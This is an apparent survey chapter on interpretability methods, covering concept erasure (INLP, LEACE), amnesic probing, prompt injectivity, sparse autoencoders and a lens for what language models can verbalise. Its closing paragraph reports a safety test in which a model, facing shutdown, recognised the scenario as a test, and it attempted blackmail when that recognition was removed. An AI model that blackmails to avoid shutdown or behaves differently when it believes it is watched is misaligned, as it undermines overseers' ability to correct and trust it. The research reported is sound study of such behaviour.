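
### Erasure

If Ψ uses a concept, removing the concept from z should change the output. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes a concept in rounds. Each round trains a linear probe to predict the concept from the activation vectors, then removes the probe's direction from every vector. The rounds continue until a new probe fails to predict the concept.

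Let colour be c = 1 for red and −1 for green, both equally common. Let n be an unrelated property that follows a standard bell curve, and let

z = (c + n, n).

The best linear probe recovers colour exactly as z₁ − z₂, so INLP's first round removes its direction, (1, −1). Both coordinates then equal (c + 2n)/2. Colour still accounts for 20% of the variance of this value, and a probe that checks its sign predicts the colour correctly 69% of the time. A second round removes the only remaining direction, which leaves (0, 0) and erases n along with colour.

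LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, needs only one step:

z′ = z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(+1/2) (z − μ).

Here μ is the average of z and Σ is its covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ^(+1/2), the pseudo-inverse of the matrix's square root, rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance. P picks out the part of the rescaled activations that is correlated with the concept, and Σ^(1/2) undoes the rescaling. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that for a yes-or-no concept, the part P picks out has at most one direction.

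In the example, LEACE subtracts c from the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The table also includes mean projection, which removes the direction between the average red vector and the average green one.

| Method | What remains of z | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | 3 |
| Mean projection | (0, n) | 2 |
| LEACE | (n, n) | 1 |

LEACE makes the smallest average squared change of any edit of this form (a linear map plus a constant) that achieves linear guardedness. Linear guardedness means that no linear reader of z′ can predict the concept better than the best constant prediction, provided the penalty for errors is a convex function of the reader's score, such as squared error or the usual logarithmic penalty.

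The proof is short for two colours. After the edit, the average of z′ is the same for red and green images, so any linear reader's score also has the same average for both. Because the penalty is convex, replacing every score with that average can't increase the expected penalty. A constant score therefore does at least as well as any linear reader's score.

If one knows the concept's value for every input, the edit can be even smaller. The oracle version in *LEACE* (2023) subtracts from each vector what a regression on the concept predicts,

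z′ = z − Σ_ZC Σ_CC⁺ (c − E[C]),

where Σ_ZC is the covariance between the representation and the concept and Σ_CC is the concept's own. For two colours, this moves the average of each group to the overall average and changes nothing else.

Another eraser, SPLINCE, also preserves the covariance between the representation and the task's correct answers. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a third eraser, RLACE, as a game between a linear predictor trained to recover the concept and an edit of limited rank chosen to prevent this.

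### The limits of the guarantee

LEACE only prevents linear classifiers from recovering a concept. In the XOR layer from earlier, neither coordinate is correlated with colour, so LEACE leaves the layer unchanged. If Ψ starts with the two ReLU neurons that recover colour, it uses colour, but the erasure test would show no effect.

Even some linear scores can remain informative when a layer is linearly guarded. Suppose one coordinate is 0 for every red image, 1 for 90% of green images and −9 for the other 10%. Its average is 0 for both colours, so the layer is linearly guarded. Yet a random green image has a higher value than a random red one 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes this gap between guardedness and AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

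The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the edit. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimated LEACE edits to remove information about whether a photograph shows a hand touching an object, using activations from the video model V-JEPA2. They then trained new probes on other images. The probes' AUROC was 0.876 when the edit was estimated from 100 images and 0.647 when it was estimated from 6,000 (chance is 0.5). So before concluding that Ψ doesn't need a concept, one should check on new data that the edit removed it.

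### Amnesic probing and its control

Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how much a model's behaviour changes after INLP removes the directions that linearly encode a concept. Removing any directions may damage the model, so a control removes the same number of random ones. The result is evidence that the model uses the concept only if removing the concept's directions changes behaviour more than the control does.

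Removing random directions can be too weak a control. Twenty random directions in a 1,024-dimensional space contain on average about 2% of the variance, while the 20 that INLP removes may contain much more. Jin and colleagues included random directions with matched variance among their controls, which is a fairer comparison. According to their review of earlier work, random controls can also vary so much in high-dimensional models that they obscure the result. They also cite a finding by Haghighatkhah and colleagues that once a single targeted projection has removed a concept, further rounds of INLP can affect the model much as random projections do. LEACE removes less unrelated information, so it is the better choice for most tests of use.

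### Why the number of rounds is not a property of the concept

INLP often needs many rounds, and some researchers have used the number of rounds to measure how widely a network spreads a concept over its activations. Jin and colleagues cite a video-model study that interpreted tens of removable directions this way. In August 2026 they proved that the number of rounds can change even when the information stays the same.

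In the example above, the layer z = (c + n, n) takes two rounds. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives (c, n), which takes one round. This change of coordinates is reversible, so both layers contain the same information. If the next layer's weights compensate for the change, the two networks give the same output for every input. The number of rounds therefore can't measure anything about what the network computes.

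Jin and colleagues' proof uses layers of the form (s + an, n), where s and n are independent and normally distributed, and the concept is whether s is positive. INLP takes one round to remove the concept if a is 0 and two otherwise. In both cases, one direction is enough to predict the concept and one well-chosen edit can remove it. For a concept with two numerical values in a four-dimensional layer, the number of directions removed increases from two to all four.

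They then tested the procedure from the video study on artificial data with 4,000 examples, running it 20 times for each value of a. With a = 0, it always stopped after one round. It did the same with a = 0.25, because the remaining signal was too weak to pass the stopping rule. For every tested value from 0.5 upwards, all 20 runs took at least two rounds, and with a = 1 the average was 5.75 rounds, even with a limit of eight.

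The same thing happens with real activations. Jin and colleagues stretched and mixed V-JEPA2's activations for the hand photographs. Before erasure, this made no difference to probe performance (AUROC 0.822). After ten rounds of erasure, new probes reached 0.665 with the original coordinates and 0.776 with the changed ones. Rotation alone had no effect.

One can avoid the problem by measuring angles with a rule that changes along with the coordinates, such as one based on the covariance matrix. But there are many such rules, and no reason to think that one is right for every concept. The result doesn't affect amnesic probing as a test of use, because that test depends on what the edit does to the output. However, a finding such as "colour occupies 30 dimensions" depends on the procedure as much as on the layer.

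### Edits that change too much

Kumar and colleagues objected in 2022 that erasing a concept also removes features correlated with it. In the earlier data set, 90% of odd digits are red and 90% of even digits are green. If the layer contains parity but not colour, using LEACE to erase colour deletes parity completely, because the two are correlated. A network that has to tell odd digits from even ones then drops to chance, wrongly suggesting that it used colour. Amnesic probing's control wouldn't reveal the mistake, because removing a random direction hardly affects parity.

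If the layer contains both parity p and colour c, each coded as 1 or −1, LEACE leaves p − 0.8c in the first coordinate. In the 90% of images where parity and colour agree, this equals 0.2p, a fifth of the original parity signal.

The best fix is to calculate the edit on balanced data, where colour and parity are independent. LEACE then changes nothing in the layer that contains only parity, and removes only colour from the layer that contains both. SPLINCE, which protects the task's answers, can't help with the parity-only layer, because the direction it has to remove is the same one it has to keep. With synthetic digits, we can also test directly whether the network uses colour by repainting them. If changing a red 3 to green never changes the output, the network doesn't use colour, whatever the result of the erasure test.

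Makelov and colleagues raised a different objection in 2023, that an edit can change the output through a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs. Suppose z = (c, m), where c encodes colour (1 for red, −1 for green), m is 0 for every natural image, and the next layer outputs m. The network therefore ignores colour. But replacing a red image's value along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 with a green image's value changes the vector from (1, 0) to (0, −1), which changes the output from 0 to −1.

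The direction v combines a coordinate that varies with colour but has no effect on the output with another, m, that affects the output but never varies in natural images. The edit used the difference in colour to push m to a value that no natural image produces, so the output changed as though the network had responded to colour. TCAV would have the same problem with this direction, because the derivative of the output along v isn't zero.

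A simple check is to split v into its two parts. Swapping c alone leaves the output at 0, and m is the same for red and green images, so neither part supports the claim. Another check is to compare the edited vectors with real activations, since (0, −1) is unlike any of them. These checks matter most for directions chosen by a search for their effect on the output. By contrast, a regularised probe trained to predict colour would put no weight on m, because m never varies.

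One defence of such edits is that whether m is "dormant" depends on the data. If other inputs activate m, the edit has revealed a real mechanism, though not necessarily one for colour. The claim should then be about those inputs, and any test of it must include them.

An edit with no effect can also be misleading. Ravichander and colleagues argue that a model that keeps its accuracy after a property is suppressed doesn't need that property, and that this conclusion is stronger than any drawn from a drop in accuracy. But a model may use colour when it is available and manage without it when it isn't, or it may recover colour through a connection that skips the edited layer. It is therefore better to check whether individual outputs change than whether overall accuracy does.

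### Information that a vision-language model leaves unused

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns the image into a representation, which a language model takes as input together with the question. Here Φ is the encoder and Ψ is everything after it, so we can ask whether the language model uses what the encoder provides.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Fu et al., 2025) reports that vision-language models answer less accurately than their vision encoders would allow. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that failures with basic shapes and simple visual arithmetic may come from the language model, even when the encoder's representation is adequate.

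One way to test whether a model uses what it encodes is to get the answer to a question, such as which of two points is closer to the camera, both from the encoder's activations, for instance with a probe, and from the complete model, using the same images. If the probe does well and the model is near chance, the information was in the activations but didn't reach the model's answer. Trying several wordings of the question makes the comparison fairer, because the probe was trained on the task and the model may have misunderstood it.

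A model's answers alone can't establish whether it uses what it encodes. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) tested models with classic visual illusions and altered versions of them. Many models gave the same answer even when the alteration had made it wrong, which the paper attributes largely to language habits and memorised templates. But the paper also lists entangled visual representations and low image resolution as possible causes. In those cases, the encoder may never have provided the information in a usable form, and training the language model to rely more on the image would not solve the problem.

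### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Ψ can't use a concept that z doesn't encode. If measurements seem to show that it does, at least one of them must be wrong or incomplete.

| Outcome | Evidence that supports it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded and used | A probe finds the concept in balanced data, and several edits that change only this concept move the output more than control edits do | Glasses in FaceNet, though the edits still need controls |
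| Encoded but not used | A probe finds the concept, and edits that verifiably change or remove it leave individual outputs the same | The faint colour coordinate when the next weight is zero |
| Neither encoded nor used | Linear and nonlinear probes fail although they succeed on an earlier layer, inputs with the same z vary freely in the concept, and changing it in the input leaves z and the output the same | Background colour in SqueezeNet after 36,000 steps, as far as the generated images and the explained share can establish it |
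| Apparently used but not encoded | Probes fail, but an edit changes the output; look for a stronger reader, a connection that skips the layer, a correlated feature or a dormant pathway | Colour in the XOR layer, if one tries only linear probes |

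## Measuring language models and vision-language models

One can repaint the background of a coloured-digit image without changing the rest, but changing one property of a sentence usually changes others too. Making the subject of "The dog runs" plural also changes the verb, and making a sentence more formal may replace most of its words. Language models also receive text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "dog" and "dogs". Two texts that differ in exactly one concept, as the definition of invariance requires, are therefore hard to find and may not exist.

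The representation is also more complicated, because a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, computes a vector of activations, called the hidden state, at every token position in every layer. In a decoder-only transformer, which predicts text one token at a time, the state at each position depends on that token and the ones before it. The model predicts the next token from the state at the last position, so that state is the natural choice for z.

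### Different prompts almost never share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers almost surely give different prompts different states at the last position. ("Injective" is another word for one-to-one.) The theorem has four conditions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a prompt are finite.
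- Every component is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU doesn't.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof considers the squared distance between the states of two prompts s and s′ as a function of the weights θ,

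h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²,

where r is the last state. The two-pixel layer is a small example. If it outputs a + wb, the images (3, 7) and (7, 3) give

h(w) = (3 + 7w − 7 − 3w)² = 16(w − 1)².

This is zero only at w = 1, and a random draw from a continuous distribution has no chance of being exactly 1. For a transformer, h is real-analytic, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights for which the two states differ.

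They then show that training doesn't undo this. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of possible weights, but it can't squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. So the trained weights also have zero probability of making two given prompts collide. Since the number of prompts is finite, this holds for all pairs at once.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They ran 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, other web text and computer code through several models and compared the states for all of the roughly 5 billion pairs of prompts. No two states were closer than 0.000001, their threshold for a collision. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. In a harder test, they added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest states, which makes about 343 billion pairs for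 Gemma 3 1B, and again found no collisions. But the tested prompts are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so most of the support for the general claim comes from the theorem.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. Suppose a state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so a prompt of 4,000 tokens can contain about 68,000 bits. There are therefore more such prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state, though anyone using the model may never come across such a pair. Rounding the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits also produced no collisions.

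The paper's recovery algorithm, SIPIT, reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states of one layer:

1. Run the model on candidate first tokens until one gives the observed state at the first position.
2. Keep that token and try candidates for the second position in the same way.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts it was tested on with GPT-2 Small. This took 28 seconds on average when it used gradients to choose candidates, compared with 3,890 seconds when it tried them in random order. With 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 50 ten-token prompts without error. However, SIPIT needs the states at every position, while the theorem is about the last position alone. Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from the last state to future work.

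*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers are not invertible in the strict mathematical sense, because many of their components are not one-to-one. For example, layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 3, 4) give the same result. Language models are invertible only on restricted inputs, such as real text. A search over arbitrary inputs can find one that looks nothing like the original but produces nearly the same output, much like the metamers of image networks. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only sequences of real tokens.

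Strict loss is therefore the wrong test for these models. If no two prompts share a state, the preimage of z contains only one prompt, and there is no left-out variation to sample. Every concept in the prompt then counts as encoded, as in any one-to-one network, with or without training. Nikolaou and colleagues correctly conclude that when a probe fails, the cause isn't missing information. But since this is also true of untrained models, their result can't show what a model has learned to keep. Finding that out requires measuring which information a given reader can use, or which information the rest of the model uses.

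A model can still become nearly insensitive to a property. No token represents a mixture of two countries, so Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), mixed the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", varying the proportions from all of one country to all of the other. In the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's language model, the activations changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the model, they stayed close to those for one country and switched sharply to the other at a certain proportion. These layers distinguish the two countries clearly but retain little readable information about the exact mixture.

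### Linear and nonlinear readers can disagree

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, a task with 97 possible answers. They replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network, which gave the right answer about 95% of the time. A linear probe on the same hidden states was right only about 20% of the time, so the states encoded the answer mostly in a form that a linear probe could not recover. In some training runs, however, the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and linear probes also worked.

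An ordinary language model has a linear output layer, which multiplies the last hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token. Attention, which moves information between positions, also applies a linear map to that information. Saurez and colleagues argue that any concept these parts use must lie in the same directions in every context. This is a good reason to try linear probes first on language models. But transformers also have nonlinear layers, which may extract concepts that a linear probe can't.

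Their argument also suggests a way to build a probe without labelled examples. To find the direction for France, one runs the word "France" through the model and subtracts the average vector for other country names. In 91.5% of LLaMA 3 8B's attention heads, the vector for a country's name was more similar to the vectors for texts that implied that country than to those for other countries. For emotions, the figure was 89.6%.

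### Paraphrases and changes of meaning

Researchers can rarely change a single concept in a text, so they compare paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the meaning, with semantic flips, which change the meaning through a small edit such as replacing "dog" with "cat". Paraphrases alone are not enough, because a layer that gave every text nearly the same vector would also look stable.

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, look for directions in which z changes a lot when the meaning changes and little under paraphrase. They score each direction v by the ratio

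λ(v) = (vᵀ S_sc v) / (vᵀ S_sp v).

The numerator is the average squared movement of z along v when the meaning changes, and the denominator is the same average for paraphrases. Suppose both kinds of rewriting move z by 4 along one direction, while changes of meaning move it by 2 and paraphrases by 0.1 along another. The first direction has more variance, but its ratio is 4²/4² = 1. The second has a ratio of 2²/0.1² = 400, so it better distinguishes changes of meaning from changes of wording.

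Dasgupta and colleagues report that such directions appear in particular ranges of layers, and that changing the meaning moves z mostly outside the directions associated with paraphrasing. Their edits also suggest that the stable directions affect the output.

The ratio is easy to overestimate when there are few paraphrases. If z has 4,096 coordinates, 20 paraphrases of a text can move it in at most 20 independent directions. In the remaining 4,076, the denominator is zero. The method adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but such a direction still gets a high ratio if changes of meaning move z along it, even if a 21st paraphrase would too. The directions should therefore be tested on paraphrases that were not used to find them.

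*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) applied the same idea to models that score how well a caption matches an image. The study used 40,000 photographs from the COCO collection, each with five human-written captions. A program created up to six paraphrases of each caption, for instance by adding "a photo of" or reordering clauses. It also created flips by using short word lists to replace one object, colour or number with another. This gave about 1.2 million paraphrases but only 80,632 flips, because most captions contained no word from the lists.

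The invariance error is the average absolute change in the matching score when a paraphrase replaces the original caption. The sensitivity gap is the average drop in the score when a flipped caption replaces the original. The positive rate is how often the original caption scores higher than the flipped one, and chance is 50%.

| Model | Invariance error | Sensitivity gap | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
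| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 86.6% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 90.8% |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 0.005 | 0.030 | 89.6% |
| SigLIP base, 224 pixels | 0.055 | −0.017 | 47.4% |
| SigLIP2 base, 224 pixels | 0.041 | 0.008 | 64.9% |

Changing a caption's meaning moved EVA02-CLIP's score six times as much as paraphrasing it did. The score was less stable under harder paraphrases, with invariance error rising from 0.004 for simple additions to 0.009 for changes in grammar and vocabulary, about the same as for CLIP. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored the original caption above the flipped one in 95.5% of cases when the flip changed an object, 82.7% when it changed a colour and 66.5% when it changed a number, so its matching score is much less reliable for counting objects than for identifying them.

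SigLIP scored the original caption higher than one with the wrong object only 46.6% of the time. This is surprising because SigLIP often does well at naming objects in photographs, which requires ranking "dog" above "cat" for a picture of a dog. Lee suggests that the training objective is responsible, because SigLIP learns to score each image-caption pair separately, while CLIP learns to rank captions against each other. A mistake in preparing the text for SigLIP could also produce accuracy near chance, so the first step should be to rule this out.

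Even a perfect model might not reach 100%, because some flips leave the caption true. If a photograph shows both a dog and a cat on a sofa, "a cat on a sofa" is as accurate as "a dog on a sofa". The matching score also depends only on the component of the caption's vector along the image's vector, so a paraphrase that moves the caption's vector at right angles to the image's vector leaves the score unchanged. The test therefore measures which changes affect the match, and a probe on the caption's vector might find much more information.

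### Images that an encoder barely distinguishes

Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar encoder to turn images into vectors called embeddings. In 2024, Tong and colleagues looked for pairs of images that people can easily tell apart but that have very similar CLIP embeddings. They found these "CLIP-blind pairs" by looking for images whose embeddings were much less similar in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions.

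Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are very similar but still √(2 − 2 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32 apart. If that difference is consistent, a probe may be able to detect it, as in the example of the faint colour. A CLIP-blind pair is good evidence that cosine similarity misses a visible difference, but you need a probe to find out whether the difference is also hard to read from the embedding.

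Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, tested CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on rotated letters and handwritten characters. For all four, the similarity between an image and its rotated copy fell as the angle increased. It fell most for DINOv2 and less for SigLIP and the Qwen encoder. The newer Qwen encoder's higher similarity isn't necessarily an advantage, because the encoder may also give different characters more similar embeddings.

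They then showed complete vision-language models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the percentage of true rotations that each model recognised.

| Model | Photographs | Sketches of objects | Handwritten characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.3% | 73.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 55.3% | 14.5% | 13.6% |
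| Qwen3-VL-30B | 29.2% | 5.7% | 13.5% |

The models, all from 2025, rarely mistook a different image for a rotated copy, partly because several nearly always answered "no". Qwen3-VL-8B recognised 0.2% of rotated printed letters but rejected every false pair, so its overall accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. GPT-5.2 recognised more rotated characters than Gemini but also accepted more false pairs, and Gemini was slightly more accurate overall (76.9% against 75.6%).

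Changes of scale were easier, with Gemini scoring 99.8% on photographs and 82.6% on handwritten characters. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely more on recognising familiar objects than on comparing shapes. The drop in accuracy from photographs to sketches supports this, since both were rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The characters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees, so the results for characters aren't directly comparable with the other two columns.

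The models were also more accurate when asked whether two images showed the same object than when asked whether one was a rotated version of the other. If the encoder processes the images without the question as input, as is usual, its embeddings are the same for both questions. At least part of the failure must then arise later, in how the language model uses the embeddings.

### Sparse autoencoders as lists of concepts

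Probes and rewrites test concepts that someone has already chosen. A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidates from the activations themselves. It has many more units than z has coordinates, and each unit i has a direction dᵢ of length 1. In a common version, the autoencoder computes the activation of each unit and then reconstructs z as a weighted sum:

f = max(0, Wz + c)

ẑ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ.

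Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise

‖z − ẑ‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few units respond to each input. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a unit most and give the unit a label, such as "snakes" or "legal language".

A concept can be missing from this list even though z encodes it. Suppose z contains directions p for "animal", q₁ for "dog" and q₂ for "snake", all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A text about dogs gives p + q₁ and one about snakes gives p + q₂. An autoencoder with one unit for each direction needs two active units for either text, with a total activity of 2. If it instead has one unit for p + q₁ and another for p + q₂, each text needs only one active unit, with an activity of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct z equally well, but the second has a lower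 penalty, so training leads to the second. This effect, called feature splitting, leaves "dog" and "snake" on the list but not "animal", although a probe along p would detect every animal.

In a related problem, called absorption, the general unit exists but has gaps. Suppose most animals give p alone and only snakes give p + q₂. The sparsest solution is one unit for p and another for p + q₂, so the "animal" unit responds to every animal except snakes. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that this happens in practice. It also cites a finding that autoencoders trained on similar data can learn entirely different dictionaries, so a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another.

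A plain probe is usually a better choice than a sparse autoencoder when the concept of interest is already known. According to Saurez and colleagues, a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders did not consistently beat simple linear methods on probing tasks. Unlike probes, however, sparse autoencoders can turn up candidate concepts that nobody thought to test. Researchers can then collect labelled examples of such a concept and train a probe on them.

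Gentile and colleagues identify concepts in CLIP's attention heads without using activations. They take the matrix that determines what a head adds to the representation and split it into its main output directions. They then describe each direction as a combination of a few words or phrases from a fixed list. They described one direction with phrases including "pink red", "red telephone" and "scarlet reds", and another with several phrases about winter. This method avoids the bias of any particular set of images, but it only shows what a head can add to the representation, which may differ from what it adds for a given image.

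The result also depends on the list of phrases. Zhao and colleagues proved that a fixed vocabulary that doesn't match the concepts in an embedding can leave part of the embedding unexplained. They instead learn the directions from the embeddings and label them afterwards. When they removed background-related directions from CLIP's embeddings, the classifier's accuracy rose by 22.6% on the group of images where it had done worst.

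### What a language model can report

Asking a language model what it is thinking about would be much simpler than training probes. Gurnee and colleagues studied which of a model's internal representations it can put into words, using Anthropic's own Claude models. For each layer ℓ they calculated the average effect of a small change in a hidden state on the final layer,

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

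where t is the position of the change and t′ is the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and 1,000 texts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's output matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. The J-space consists of all the activation vectors that one can build from a small number of these directions, typically no more than 25.

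Gurnee and colleagues represented each of many concepts as a vector, which they obtained by asking the model to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. The J-space accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They also tested which part of the vector the model uses. In one test, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it. In another, it answered questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" In both tests, they swapped the concept for another and checked whether the answer changed to match.

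| What they swapped | Naming a chosen item | Question with an unstated step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept vector in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Rest of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Rest of the vector, with the J-space part held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The first column counts a swap as successful if the new item is among the model's five most likely answers, and the second only if it is the most likely. They scaled the edits for naming an item to the same size, so the larger effect of the J-space part is not due to a larger edit. The small effect of the remaining part mostly disappeared when they kept that part from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

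Some of the results in the first column follow from the lens's design, which selects directions by their effect on words. The second column is more informative because the model never says "spider". When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The model also uses information that is not in the J-space at the time. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed length, it broke its own lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties made no difference. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear in the lens. It answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". The pattern was similar across eleven passages.

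In another test, the name of a passage's language appeared in the lens regardless of the task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected when a sentence in French interrupted it. A concept can therefore be in the J-space even when the model doesn't use that representation for the task.

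These experiments support the claim that what a model can report at a given moment is a subset of what it encodes. They don't show that there are concepts it can never report, because the model could report the line length once someone asked. The 6–7% is a share of variance, not the fraction of concepts that a model can report, and the same concept has parts both inside and outside the J-space.

The lens only has directions for single tokens, so it may miss a concept that takes several words to name, even if the model can describe it. It finds little in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether this reflects the model or a weakness of the lens. Swaps also fail often. When the researchers exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength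 of the swap. Numbers did worst, perhaps because the model represents them in directions that the lens doesn't capture.

Despite these limits, the lens can find concepts that affect a model's behaviour before the model mentions them. In one safety test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. While it was still reading, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens. After the directions for these and related words were removed, the model said it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none. Recognising the test had evidently affected its behaviour, although it still refused to blackmail anyone in most runs without that recognition.
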